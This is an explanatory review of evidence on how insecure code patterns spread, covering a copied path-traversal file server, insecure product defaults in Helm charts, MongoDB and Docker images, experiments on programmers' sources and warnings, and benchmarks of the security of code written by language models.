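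Of the 464 projects that received full details of the flaw, 63 (14%) fixed it. Among the 31 very popular projects that received private reports, 13 fixed it. Among the 433 that received a proposed change publicly, 50 did. Akhoundali and colleagues did not notify most projects that were unpopular or no longer maintained. Of the maintainers who turned the change down, two said the code was only for development and two thought the report was spam. The researchers reply that a development server can still expose a programmer's machine to other people on the same network.

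### Eight chatbots asked for a file server

The team then asked chatbots to write a static file server without third-party libraries. In one version, the first request didn't mention security, and a second message asked the chatbot to make its code secure. In the other, the first request asked for a secure server. The researchers repeated each version ten times per chatbot, for a total of 80 answers, and attacked the resulting code.

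| Request | Vulnerable answers (of 80) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 76 | 95% |
| Follow-up asking to make that code secure | 42 | 52.5% |
| Security requested at the start | 56 | 70% |

The 80 answers came from eight chatbots or chatbot modes. The paper's discussion names GPT-3.5 and three modes of Microsoft's Copilot ("creative", "balanced" and "precise"). The trade site Cyber Security News also lists GPT-4, Claude and Gemini in *New Study Uncovers Vulnerable Code Pattern Exposes GitHub Projects To Path Traversal*. GPT-3.5 and Copilot's balanced mode never produced a safe server, whatever the request. Copilot's precise mode was the best at repairing its own code.

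Asking for security helped, more so as a follow-up than in the first request. Only four of the first answers were safe, so the follow-up must have repaired at least 34 of the other 76. Chatbots may be better at spotting a missing check in finished code than at including it while writing, but the experiment didn't test this. With only eight chatbots, one or two could account for much of the difference. Copilot's creative mode went against the trend and did better when the first request mentioned security.

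Lack of ability can't fully explain the failures. GPT-4 could add a working check when the researchers specified one, but at least six of its ten first answers must have been vulnerable, because only four first answers across all the chatbots were safe.

The ban on third-party libraries probably raised the rates. Programmers often serve files through an established package that may already contain the check, but this request made the chatbot write the file-serving code itself. The 95% is therefore a rate for one narrow task, not a general rate of insecure code.

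The models are also old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with the same prompts on models from 2025 or 2026, so the nearest evidence comes from broader tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Popular LLMs Found to Produce Vulnerable Code by Default*, the security company Backslash tested seven then-current versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and path traversal was among the flaws that appeared even when prompts asked for security. AppSec Santa's *AI Code Security Study 2026* found weaknesses in 26.7% of the JavaScript samples from each of three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used different tasks and counted many kinds of weakness, so the drop from 95% to 26.7% doesn't measure progress on path traversal. Newer models probably still write insecure code at times, but these tests don't show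 how often they would get this file server wrong.

### Where the models could have learned it

Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the chatbots have learned the vulnerable pattern, and describe them as apparently "poisoned" by its many copies, though nobody planted the example to cause harm. This is plausible because the code had been public for over a decade, in many variations, on sites whose text often goes into pretraining.

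The chatbot test alone can't confirm that the code came from the Gist, because the researchers checked whether they could break into each server, not where its code came from. As with the empty TrustManager in Android apps, similar code doesn't prove copying. Joining the requested path to a folder name is the obvious way to write a file server, and a model might do this from general knowledge of Node.js.

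Even if the models did learn it from copies, the test can't separate one source from another. Akhoundali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the GitHub projects or the tutorials and forum answers had more influence. If the models learned the pattern from a few heavily duplicated tutorials, correcting or removing those pages before the next round of training might help a good deal, but if they learned it from thousands of separate projects, fixing 63 of them would change very little. To find out which source had more influence, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with and without each one and give them the same request.

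## Surveys of vendor documentation and the defaults that products ship with

A user can correctly follow an accurate official installation guide and still end up with an unsafe system. Such guides usually take a new user to a running product in as few steps as possible, so they cover only the settings the product needs to start. Every other setting keeps the vendor's default, which may leave the product open to the internet without a password.

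Much of the evidence concerns Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of machines called a cluster. Setting up a program on Kubernetes can require many configuration files, so vendors often package them as a chart for Helm, a widely used installation tool. A user who installs the chart without changes accepts all of its default values, often without opening the files.

### Apache Pinot's reference setup

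Apache Pinot is a database for fast analysis of large amounts of data. Its official documentation directed Kubernetes users to a Helm chart in the project's GitHub repository for a quick installation. *The Risk of Default Configuration*, by Microsoft security researchers Katchinskiy and Weizman (2025), described what that chart set up.

The chart used "LoadBalancer" services to make Pinot's main components reachable at external addresses. These included the broker, which answers queries about the stored data, and the controller, which manages the system through a web dashboard on port 9000. Neither required a login, so anyone who found the addresses could read the data and administer the database. Microsoft had recently identified several incidents in which attackers got into Pinot users' data through such setups.

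The documentation called the configuration a reference setup that users might want to modify. It didn't mention that the setup was severely insecure, so a reader could easily take this as advice about memory or the number of machines. A coding agent following the guide would have little more information, because the settings that expose the services are in the chart's files.

Katchinskiy and Weizman looked for similar cases by searching GitHub for configuration files containing text such as `type: LoadBalancer`, sorting the results by popularity, and installing the applications in a test environment. Most had at least basic password protection, but a small group had no login or came with a fixed username and password. The researchers don't say how many applications they tested, so their search shows that Pinot wasn't the only such case, but not how common the problem is.

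Meshery, a tool for managing clusters, had a login page, but anyone who could reach the page could create an account and then start new programs on the cluster. The official chart for Selenium Grid, which automates browser tests, kept it off the internet, but several widely referenced GitHub examples exposed it. One of these examples, in Kubernetes' own repository, opened a port on every machine in the cluster, which often leaves the firewall as the only defence.

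### AI software with the same defaults

In May 2026 Microsoft reported similar problems in software for building and running AI systems. The worst default it described was in Mage AI, an open-source tool for data and AI pipelines. The official Helm chart exposed Mage AI's web interface to the internet on port 6789 with no login. Visitors could run shell commands through it, and the chart gave the program an account with effectively full control of the cluster. Attackers exploited this setup on real systems. After Microsoft reported the problem, Mage AI turned authentication on by default.

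Microsoft defines an "exploitable misconfiguration" as a user's configuration choice that leaves a powerful function exposed without enough protection. This definition puts too much responsibility on users in this case, since anyone who installed the official chart without changing its settings got the dangerous combination.

Two other products, kagent and Microsoft's own AutoGen Studio, are not open to the internet by default, but neither requires a login. kagent runs AI agents on Kubernetes, and AutoGen Studio is for building systems of several agents. If a user makes kagent publicly reachable, a stranger can extract the keys to the owner's AI services or ask kagent's agents to start programs with high privileges.

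Microsoft also examined servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to tools and data. An MCP server might let an agent search a company's private code or update its support tickets. The protocol supports authorization but doesn't require it. Microsoft estimates that 15% of remote MCP servers allow unauthenticated access to sensitive internal data and operations.

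The estimate comes from signals that Microsoft's cloud security product collected, and Microsoft gives no sample size. The rate could be quite different among servers that the product doesn't monitor. The estimate also measures the rate of unsafe deployments, and some of their owners may have written their own servers without following a guide.

### Surveys of Helm charts

Wider surveys examine the packages that vendors publish. They don't sample installation guides the way researchers sampled Stack Overflow answers, so they can't show what share of official pages contain insecure code. Katchinskiy and Weizman compared Pinot's guide with what it installed, but only as a case study. Vendor text remains less well measured here than Stack Overflow.

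In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) installed 287 charts from six organisations, each in an empty cluster, with default settings or minimal changes. They checked the configuration files, then compared them with the network ports the running programs had opened. They found 634 network faults, and 259 charts (90%) had at least one.

| Purpose of the charts | Charts | Charts with a fault | Faults per chart |
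|---|---|---|---|
| For other people to reuse (Bitnami, Banzai Cloud) | 209 | 209 | 2.3 |
| Publisher's own software, built for production use (CNCF, Prometheus Community) | 35 | 32 | 3.1 |
| Mainly for the organisation itself (Wikimedia, European Environment Agency) | 46 | 18 | 0.7 |

The averages here are calculated from the paper's fault counts, and those stated in its text are somewhat higher. In both cases, the charts made for internal use had far fewer faults than the shared ones. Bufalino and colleagues explain that publishers share charts to promote adoption, so they prioritise supporting many optional features over strict defaults. An organisation that writes a chart for itself knows which features it needs.

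The most common fault, found in 241 charts, was the lack of a network policy, a rule limiting which programs in a cluster can connect to each other. Without one, Kubernetes allows all such connections by default. This is less dangerous than the Pinot case because the study assumed that an attacker already controlled one program inside the cluster, but it can still be serious. In Concourse, a system for building and testing software, the researchers used ports that should have been private to start containers of their own choosing.

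An older industry report is much more favourable. Around 2021 the security company Accurics checked popular Helm charts from publishers including Bitnami, HashiCorp and Jenkins against a standard set of security rules. According to Cloud Native Now's *Insecure Defaults Remain a Threat for Kubernetes*, Accurics found few violations and no passwords written into the charts. Insecure defaults made up 47.9% of those few violations, though Cloud Native Now notes that the report was unclear about the total.

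Bitnami's charts had few violations in one study, but in the other, all 158 had at least one fault. The charts may have changed in the years between the studies, but the tests also differed. Bufalino and colleagues counted missing network policies and looked for ports that are visible only when a program is running. Several existing scanners they tried missed most of these faults. A chart can therefore do well on a standard checklist and still have weak internal boundaries.

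The checklists can include checks that don't apply. The most common insecure default in the Accurics report was improper use of Kubernetes' "default" namespace, where programs go if nobody names another. But FAUN's *Applying Kubernetes security best practices to Helm charts* explains that this check is irrelevant for charts because of how Helm assigns namespaces.

Minna, Massacci and Tuma (2024) encountered more such problems in *Analyzing and Mitigating (with LLMs) the Security Misconfigurations of Helm Charts*. They planned to survey all 13,612 charts then on Artifact Hub, the main public directory of charts, and first tried seven scanners on 60 popular ones. Common findings included overly broad permissions and missing memory limits. But one scanner warned of access to the host machine's files even when the list of shared folders was empty. Another accepted an empty network policy that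 had no effect, and a check that a memory limit existed accepted "john" as the limit.

The number of rules also varies between these scanners, from 14 in Kubeaudit to 146 in KICS, according to *Mapping of CIS Cloud Security Policies and Security Best Practices* (2025). A chart may therefore get more warnings from KICS simply because KICS applies more rules.

In another survey of Artifact Hub, De Roover and colleagues collected 9,482 charts and looked for outdated and vulnerable software in the container images the charts install. *The Kubernetes Security Landscape* (2024) reports that such software put 93.7% of the charts at risk. The figure reflects old software with known flaws, which updates can fix, so it shouldn't be used as a rate of unsafe default settings.

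### What the scanners flagged on Docker Hub

A container image packages a program with the other software it needs. People download images from Docker Hub, a public registry, and often build new images on top of them. For *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026) catalogued 12.7 million Docker Hub repositories. They ranked each image by its own downloads plus those of images built on it, then ran six scanners on the top 52,895, which accounted for 84.7% of all recorded downloads.

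One scanner, TruffleHog, which searches for secrets such as passwords and access keys, flagged 76.9% of the images, with 4.9 million detections in total. The researchers checked a random sample of 1,100 detections by hand and found only three plausible working credentials. About 60% of the detections were checksums (codes that verify a file is intact) and operating system data, and others were test files, placeholders and examples from documentation.

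Three in 1,100 is about 0.3%, which suggests roughly 13,000 plausible credentials among the 4.9 million detections. Because the estimate rests on only three cases, the true number could be from about 5,000 to 40,000. The 0.3% can't be converted into a share of images because detections cluster heavily. The median image had 13 and one had 19,856. In an earlier study, Dahlmanns and colleagues tried to validate the secrets they found and put the share at 8.5% of images.

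The scanner for unsafe settings flagged 98.0% of the images. Nearly all of them lacked "content trust", a check on an image's signature. The person downloading an image normally turns that check on, so its absence is little evidence of how the publisher built the image. The next most common finding, at 94.1%, was a missing health check (a command that tests whether the program is still working), which mainly affects reliability.

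Among the findings more relevant to security, 79.1% of images had no dedicated user account, so the program runs as root, the account with full privileges inside the container. The scanner also reported an empty user password in 9.2% and a possible stored credential in 19.5%. Kapelinski and colleagues checked TruffleHog's detections by hand but not these settings, and the credential figure in particular could include many false alarms.

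An image's download count had almost no correlation with its number of known vulnerabilities, so popularity was a poor indicator of safety, as votes were on Stack Overflow. The vulnerability counts are themselves uncertain, because only 2.7% of the distinct vulnerabilities were found by all three scanners, while 66.8% were found by just one.

### The 84.5% figure for Terraform

Terraform creates servers, storage and access permissions in the cloud from written configuration files. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026), a paper about repairs written by language models, cites a finding that 84.5% of surveyed Terraform repositories had a weakness called "admin by default". Alsaid and colleagues take this to mean that overly broad cloud permissions are among the most widespread security defects. The figure comes from Vo, Dao and Fukuda's *Harnessing LLMs for Code Smell Detection in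 Terraform IaC* (2025), but *TerraProbe* does not describe how that study chose its repositories or detected the weakness.

Earlier work uses the label more narrowly. *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019) defines "admin by default" as making default users administrators, and gives the example of a script that creates a user called "admin" with the password "admin". *IntelliSA* (2026) uses essentially the same definition. A cloud permission that lets a program read every file in an account also grants too much access, but it is a different fault.

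People also apply the label inconsistently. *Do Experts Agree About Smelly Infrastructure* found that raters varied considerably in how they interpreted "admin by default" and were more likely to misidentify it than most other weaknesses of this kind. Vo and colleagues studied how to detect such weaknesses with language models, so detection errors may also have affected the count.

Direct evidence casts doubt on 84.5% as an estimate of how often Terraform permissions are too broad. *Exploring Security Practices in Infrastructure as Code* (2023) checked public Terraform code and found that statements granting all privileges were very rare. Most access policies listed the specific actions they allowed. Passwords and keys were also rare. Of 4,143 checks for secrets, 57 failed, and only 17 of those failures involved actual secrets. A policy can list specific actions and still allow too many,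 so these findings don't show that Terraform permissions are generally tight.

### What happened when MongoDB changed its default

By default, the popular database MongoDB once accepted connections from any network address, written as `0.0.0.0` in its configuration, and didn't require a password. A developer, Roman Shtylman, raised the problem with the network default in 2012. According to Security Affairs' *MongoDB admins exposed 600 terabytes of data by using un-patched versions*, MongoDB still listened on all addresses by default until version 2.4.14. Newer versions listened only on localhost, so they accepted connections only from the same machine.

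Earlier in 2015, John Matherly, the founder of Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found about 30,000 databases that remained open to anyone, holding 595.2 terabytes of data. By December, the count had risen to 35,000 databases holding 684.8 terabytes (Loeb, 2015).

Many of the exposed databases ran version 3.0, which had the safer default. Dissent (2015), in *Number of leaking MongoDB databases increasing*, quotes Matherly as concluding that a lot of people were changing the setting to something less secure without adding a firewall. Loeb mentions that some users may instead have upgraded but kept an old configuration file, which would have prevented the new default from taking effect.

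The rise doesn't show that the change failed. The counts cover only exposed databases, so if MongoDB was gaining users quickly, the exposed share could have fallen while the number rose. Without the change, there might have been many more. The counts are also rough. SecurityWeek reported that students at Saarland University had found nearly 40,000 exposed databases in February 2015, more than either of Matherly's totals. Some of the counted databases may not have held real data. Shodan's *It's the Data, Stupid* suggests that the 319 named "hackedDB" might be decoys set up to study attackers.

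MongoDB had changed only one of the two defaults, and it still required no password in 2016. That year the security company Rapid7 wrote that its testers had found it open to outside connections "more than a few times" (*Pentesting in the Real World Going Bananas with MongoDB*). A user whose website runs on a different machine from the database has to let the database accept outside connections. The easiest way is to change the address it listens on to `0.0.0.0`, but anyone can then connect if there is no password and no firewall.

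Python's 2014 change to certificate checking probably met less resistance than MongoDB's new default, because most websites already had valid certificates and ordinary programs kept working, while MongoDB's default blocked remote connections that many users needed. In *Database security and defaults*, Ayende, who makes the competing database RavenDB, points to a question from a user who could connect with the address set to `0.0.0.0` but not with the local-only setting. An agent that tests only whether the connection succeeds would also conclude that `0.0.0.0` is the right setting.

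Other vendors were slow to require passwords too. *NoSQL Breakdown* (2020), a study of databases similar to MongoDB, reports that most offered access control but did not require authentication by default. Ayende planned for RavenDB 4.0 to require authentication whenever a user opened the database to other machines. Users could override this rule only by changing a separate setting.

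## Experiments that gave programmers different sources

Surveys can show that public advice and finished software contain the same unsafe code, but they can't rule out that careless programmers choose worse sources. Someone who cares little about certificates might go straight to the quickest forum answer, but might have written equally unsafe code with the official manual open. An experiment can separate the effect of the source from the programmer's carelessness by assigning sources at random, which should give every group a similar mix of careful and careless people. A large difference between the groups' code is then good evidence that the sources caused it.

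### Android programmers with one kind of source each

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment with 54 Android programmers that they first published in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking for*. Participants had taken a course in Android programming or had at least a year's experience, and they had to pass a short test of basic knowledge. Most (89%) were students, and 14 had a programming job or had recently had one.

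One group could use only Stack Overflow, a second only the official Android documentation, and a third only two books, one about Android security. The fourth could use any source. The researchers assigned participants to groups in rotation rather than randomly, but participants still couldn't choose a group based on the source they preferred.

Everyone had the same four tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each, and the instructions did not mention security. In one task, they had to switch a connection to HTTPS although the name on the server's certificate didn't match its address. A safe solution might make an exception for that certificate alone, while an unsafe one might accept any certificate, as `verify=False` does. The other tasks were to store a user's password, to let other apps by the same developer use part of the app, and to make a button dial a support number. The researchers checked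 beforehand that every source contained a safe solution to every task.

They then judged whether each solution worked and, if it did, whether it was secure.

| Source | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow only | 35 | 18 | 17 | 51.4% |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 | 65.5% |
| Books only | 37 | 27 | 10 | 73.0% |
| Official documentation only | 21 | 18 | 3 | 85.7% |

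The Stack Overflow group solved 67% of its tasks, compared with 40% for the documentation group, but the documentation group's working code was secure much more often. Both differences were statistically significant.

Each group produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure, about a third of its tasks. Stack Overflow users got more code working than people with the official documentation, but nearly all of the extra code was insecure. The trade-off is usually described as one between working code and secure code, but here it was mostly between insecure code and no working code.

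The counts are also a fairer comparison than the percentages. Acar and colleagues scored security only for working code, and the people who got code working from the documentation may have been more able or may have solved easier tasks. Comparing the number of insecure solutions, 17 against 3, avoids this problem because it covers everyone in both groups.

Participants in the free-choice group could look elsewhere when they got stuck in the documentation, as programmers can outside a laboratory. They all started with Google and opened the official documentation, and all but one also visited Stack Overflow. They viewed more pages of documentation than of Stack Overflow, but as time ran out they often pasted in a Stack Overflow snippet. Their results were closer to the Stack Overflow group's than to the documentation group's. The book group wrote the most secure working code, but only one free-choice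 participant consulted a book.

### What the participants were missing

Many people in the documentation and book groups could explain the safe approach correctly but couldn't turn it into code. One knew which permission the app needed but not where to put it. Stack Overflow users typically searched for their error message and found a snippet that made the error go away. Some recognised the danger, including one who said "I know this is a very bad idea" but used the snippet anyway.

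Most participants gave security little thought. They were asked to think aloud, and in 79% of tasks they weren't heard mentioning it. Only four people searched for "secure" or "security". The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they considered security, which makes it less likely that the Stack Overflow group simply cared less about it. Professionals completed more tasks than the other participants, but their working solutions were only slightly more often secure (69% compared with 66%).

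Participants opened 139 Stack Overflow threads. The 2016 abstract reports that only 17% of them contained secure snippets, but the later account shows that this percentage is based on only the 41 threads relevant to the tasks. Seven of those 41, or 17%, had only secure code examples. Another three had both secure and insecure examples, ten had only insecure ones, and the rest had no usable code. Three of the ten threads with only insecure code discussed the risks. Half of the relevant threads with usable code therefore had no secure example.

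### Putting safe examples into official documentation

If official documentation loses readers because it lacks code they can use, its publishers could add some. Gorski, Möller and colleagues (2021) tested this in *I just looked for the solution!* by adding information about Content Security Policy to Google's documentation for putting maps on a website. The policy is a list of approved sources that a website sends to the browser, which then refuses scripts from anywhere else, limiting cross-site scripting.

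The team wrote three versions of the documentation, varying the form and placement of the security information, and tracked the eye movements of 49 participants as they worked. Readers mostly skimmed until they reached a code example. They found the security example sooner when it was close to the code for the map, and having an example significantly helped them write a secure policy. *Securely extending and running low-code applications with C#* (2023) reports that nobody set up the feature correctly with the standard documentation, and describes the participants as students with little programming experience.

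That zero is evidence of how much the standard documentation left out, not of careless readers. The original pages covered maps but not security policies, so readers would have had to know such policies existed before they could look for one.

### A warning that includes the repair

Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, put advice in the library instead, where programmers see it without looking anything up. They changed PyCrypto, a Python library for encryption, so that it printed a warning whenever someone ran code with certain weak settings. The warning included the line at fault, the risk, replacement code and instructions for switching the warning off.

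The 53 participants whose results counted were much more experienced than the Android group. They had been developing software for 16 years on average, and 48 were professionals. The researchers randomly gave each of them either the ordinary library or the changed one, and asked them to encrypt a message and to create and store a key. The warnings did not significantly affect whether the code worked, but 50.7% of working solutions were secure with the changed library, compared with 26.9% with the ordinary one.

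Many insecure solutions had faults that the warning didn't cover, so its effect is clearer in a narrower comparison. Participants saw a warning in 11 tasks and made their code secure in 8 of them. In the control group, 22 tasks involved similar mistakes, and only one ended with secure code.

Many people dropped out, which could have made the groups less alike. In the group with the changed library, 90 of 115 left before the end, compared with 34 of 62 in the control group. Only five of the 90 had seen a warning, so annoyance at the warnings can't explain why most of them left. Even if all five would have left their code insecure, the warning would still have worked in 8 of 16 cases.

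The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the replacement code, because every warning Gorski and colleagues tested included some. In five of the eight repairs, participants used the recommended cipher but in a different secure mode from the one in the example. Two of these participants seemed to have had trouble getting the suggested code to run. In these five repairs, the example mainly helped participants choose the right cipher.

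### Steering readers within Stack Overflow

In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried to make Stack Overflow safer to copy from. They trained a program to recognise insecure encryption code and searched 10,558 snippets from the site. For 99.37% of the insecure examples, the site already had a secure example for the same purpose, so readers mostly needed help finding the safe code.

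The team built a modified version of the site that put a warning around each insecure snippet, marked the faulty lines, and listed safer alternatives. If a reader copied the snippet anyway, the rest of the page blurred. The researchers randomly assigned 16 people to this version and 11 to the ordinary one. All were students, though a few had professional experience. The participants had an hour for five tasks.

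| Task | Secure with the modified site | Secure with the ordinary site |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a cipher | 86.7% | 81.8% |
| Create a secret key | 84.6% | 40.0% |
| Write a TrustManager that accepts one server's certificate | 76.9% | 33.3% |

On the other two tasks, fewer than half of the modified site's users wrote secure code, and the difference from the control group was not significant. Over all five tasks, the modified site led to significantly more secure code, with no loss of functionality.

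The TrustManager result is especially relevant because an empty TrustManager was the most widespread flaw in the 2017 survey of Android apps. The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for this task and for creating a key, so differences this large would almost never appear by chance. But the groups were small, and the percentages fit about 10 of 13 people against 3 of 9 for the TrustManager task and 11 of 13 against 4 of 10 for creating a key. The same test on those counts gives p-values of about 0.04 and 0.03. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values would indicate.

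The warnings didn't reduce the proportion of insecure snippets people copied, and Fischer and colleagues concluded that warnings alone were not enough. But users of the modified site often abandoned an insecure snippet after copying it, probably because of the blurred page, and looked for another. In one of the two less successful tasks, which involved choosing a version of the HTTPS encryption protocol, every insecure solution came from a snippet with a clear warning.

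The list of alternatives was less useful than the team had expected. Readers clicked on it only 22 times, about a tenth of their visits to secure posts, and pasted code from those visits into their solutions four times. Following a link to a safe example is an extra step for someone who already has working code on the screen.

The other task with weak results was creating a random starting value for encryption. Four insecure solutions reused code that the classifier had wrongly marked as safe. In the other insecure solutions, participants combined pieces of two secure snippets in an insecure way, so a secure snippet is reliable only if it covers the whole task.

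In a later experiment, developers could reach safe examples without an extra click. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021), in *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, collected the searches of 192 developers and found at least a 22.8% chance that one of Google's top three results led to insecure code. They then built a version of the search that ranked secure examples higher and insecure ones lower, without telling users. This second stage involved 218 developers, 161 of them professionals.

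People who used the re-ranked search more submitted more solutions that were secure and worked, while the control group, which used ordinary Google, showed no such pattern. This is weaker evidence than a difference between randomly assigned groups, because participants chose how much to search, and diligent people might both search more and write better code. But if that were the whole explanation, the control group should have shown the same pattern.

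### How much the experiments can support

Apart from the search experiment, these studies had between 27 and 54 participants, and some of their groups had fewer than 15. Studies this small can detect large effects but can't estimate their size very precisely, so the direction of the results is more reliable than any of the percentages.

The large number of students is only a limited problem. In the Android experiment, professionals' code was no more secure than the other participants' code. In the PyCrypto experiment, most of the working solutions from developers with long experience were insecure when they had no warning.

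The short tasks probably matter more. A half-hour deadline encourages programmers to paste code, and nobody reviewed the code afterwards. With more time, some participants in the documentation group might have turned their correct ideas into working programs, which would improve the official documentation's results on function and reduce the trade-off.

Most of the researchers avoided mentioning security because they wanted to see what programmers do when they are thinking about something else. The results therefore don't show how people behave when an employer asks for secure code. The PyCrypto experiment came closer, since its instructions described an app for people collecting sensitive information in dangerous places, whose devices might be confiscated and hacked. Even so, about three-quarters of the control group's working solutions were insecure, so hinting that security matters doesn't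 guarantee that people know how to achieve it.

The experiments lead to two expectations that researchers can test on any reader of technical text, including a language model. The first is that if the task stays the same and only the source changes, the share of insecure code should change. The Android experiment supports this directly.

The experiments also suggest, though less directly, that a safe example readers can use as it stands works better than a warning about an unsafe one. People pasted snippets despite clear warnings, and they did better when the documentation contained a safe example, but no experiment here compared a warning alone with a safe example alone. A fair test would compare two versions of a page that has an unsafe snippet, one with a warning added and the other with the snippet replaced by safe code that does the same job.

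## Models that look nothing up: what they write and whether training data explains it

In the experiments with programmers, researchers could change which source a person consulted for an hour or two and see how the code changed. A language model without a search tool or open files relies on the request and what it learned in training. Researchers can't swap out that training between two tasks, but they can compare the code such models write with other code, or train models on different examples and see whether the results differ.

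### Why common code is likely code

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, explain, a model generates code in the same way as other text, by predicting the next token from patterns in its training data. It adds that token to the text and predicts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

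P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given". Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose, using invented figures, that the training text contains the same certificate error many times, followed by `verify=False` in 70% of cases and by a path to a certificate file in 30%. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the model minimizes its prediction error by giving the two repairs probabilities of 70% and 30%, regardless of which is safer.

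Because of how software picks from these probabilities, an option with a modest majority in public text can become nearly universal in a model's answers. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If we treat the choice of repair as a single step, the unsafe line appears 70% of the time at T = 1 and about 99% of the time at T = 0.2. At T = 0, the software always picks the most likely option.

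### Why the commonest pattern need not win

What a model writes depends on how often a pattern follows text like the request in its training data, which may differ from how often the pattern appears overall. A request about a bank's payment system resembles different training text from a beginner's question about an error message. A model is less likely to write secure code when the request doesn't mention security, but other details in the request may still make secure code more likely.

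Models also learn from warnings and corrections. For example, `verify=False` appears in forum answers, but also in CodeQL's documentation under the label "UNSAFE". A model can write an unsafe line when asked for a script and criticise the same line when asked for a review, because the two requests resemble different kinds of training text.

After pretraining, developers train the model to follow instructions and reward some answers over others, which can change the balance again. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026), developers of popular tools have people rate the security of the code and use those ratings to discourage insecure answers. They may also remove known insecure patterns from the training data. But if the reward depends only on whether code passes ordinary tests, safe and unsafe programs that pass earn the same reward.

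In one example, Morkonda and colleagues asked Gemini and IBM's watsonx for a small Python web function that takes an image name from the URL and returns that file. Gemini's code opened whatever name the visitor supplied, which allows path traversal, as in the 2010 file server. Watsonx used a library function, `send_from_directory`, that prevents this. Both companies could have trained on many of the same public examples, so the frequency of unsafe code in those examples can't be the whole explanation. With only one answer from each tool, the difference could also be chance.

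### What recent models write

A program that does nothing has no security flaws, so a useful test must also check whether the code works. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gave six models 450 tasks each and gave no credit to 40 answers that passed the security tests but failed the functional ones. An unfinished program may pass a security test only because the attack never reaches the code it targets.

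In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, De Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families across three generations, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, both from the summer of 2026. Each model wrote 100 answers to each of 119 small tasks in five programming languages, 380,800 programs in total. The tasks involve a risky operation, but their descriptions don't mention security. The researchers ran every program on ordinary input and on an attack, and counted it as insecure only if it behaved insecurely under the attack.

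In every family, the newest models wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest ones did. But no family closed the gap between the share of code that worked and the share that was also secure. That gap can persist while both shares rise. If the share that worked rose from 60% to 90% and the share that was also secure rose from 40% to 70%, the family would be much safer, but the gap would still be 20 points. Google's models roughly followed this pattern with one attempt per task.

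Models hardly improved on some weaknesses. Most still wrote code that lets an attacker forge log entries by including line breaks in the input (CWE-117). This would be expected if most published code logs its input without cleaning it, but de Moura and colleagues didn't examine any training data. The newest proprietary models also did worse than their predecessors on some memory and integer weaknesses.

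Larger programs give a model more chances to make a mistake. In BaxBench, models write complete web back ends, the parts of websites that run on the server and handle requests. *AutoBaxBuilder* (Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used language models to create a second set of such tasks, AutoBaxBench, along with functional tests and attacks. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 307 smaller tasks described only in ordinary language.

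| Test | Tasks | Strongest result: working | Strongest result: working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 28 back ends, each in 14 frameworks | 81% | 60% |
| AutoBaxBench | 40 back ends, each in 14 frameworks | 83% | 36% |
| DUALGAUGE, Python | 307 short descriptions | nearly 39% | under 15% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best results in the first two rows. About a quarter of its working BaxBench programs were vulnerable to an attack, compared with more than half on AutoBaxBench. The new tasks were somewhat harder, but the new attacks were also better. When von Arx and colleagues generated attacks for the original BaxBench tasks, the number of the same programs marked insecure more than doubled. The researchers checked all 71 attacks by hand and found only one unsound. The 60% is therefore probably too high, though it may understate what current models can do, because the newest models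 they tested date from late 2025.

The very low DUALGAUGE scores have a different explanation. The descriptions gave no function names or existing code to fit into, and many answers failed because their output had the wrong form. Others included a security check that was too weak, so those failures weren't simply a lack of attention to security. Larger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably raise the joint score.

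Veracode, which sells code-scanning software, reports less progress than de Moura and colleagues do. In the tasks described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes a function from a comment, and a static analysis tool checks the result. Each task can be completed with either safe or unsafe code. In its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), the best of eleven new models, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the security tasks, and six others passed between 50% and 53%. The average across more than 100 models was 56% and hadn't changed over four years.

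Both results can be right. Veracode averages over many kinds of models, and that average can stay flat if weak new models are added while the best ones improve. De Moura and colleagues compared each model with its own predecessors, which is a better way to measure progress, and they ran attacks. Both found that requests for working code still often produced insecure code in 2026.

### What a mathematical proof adds

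In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tried to avoid the false alarms of static analysis by proving that some input triggers the fault. They asked seven models for 500 programs each, on tasks where mistakes are likely, such as allocating memory in C, hashing passwords and building database queries. Their tool, COBALT, flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 programs. For 1,055 of the findings, it also produced an input that causes the fault, using a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of mathematical conditions.

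The paper's typical example is one line of C:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

This reserves space for `n` four-byte whole numbers. If the computer does the multiplication in 32 bits, the result wraps around to zero at 2³². For n = 2³⁰ + 1, the product should be 2³² + 4 but becomes 4. The program then reserves room for one number and may write a billion more into memory that belongs to something else.

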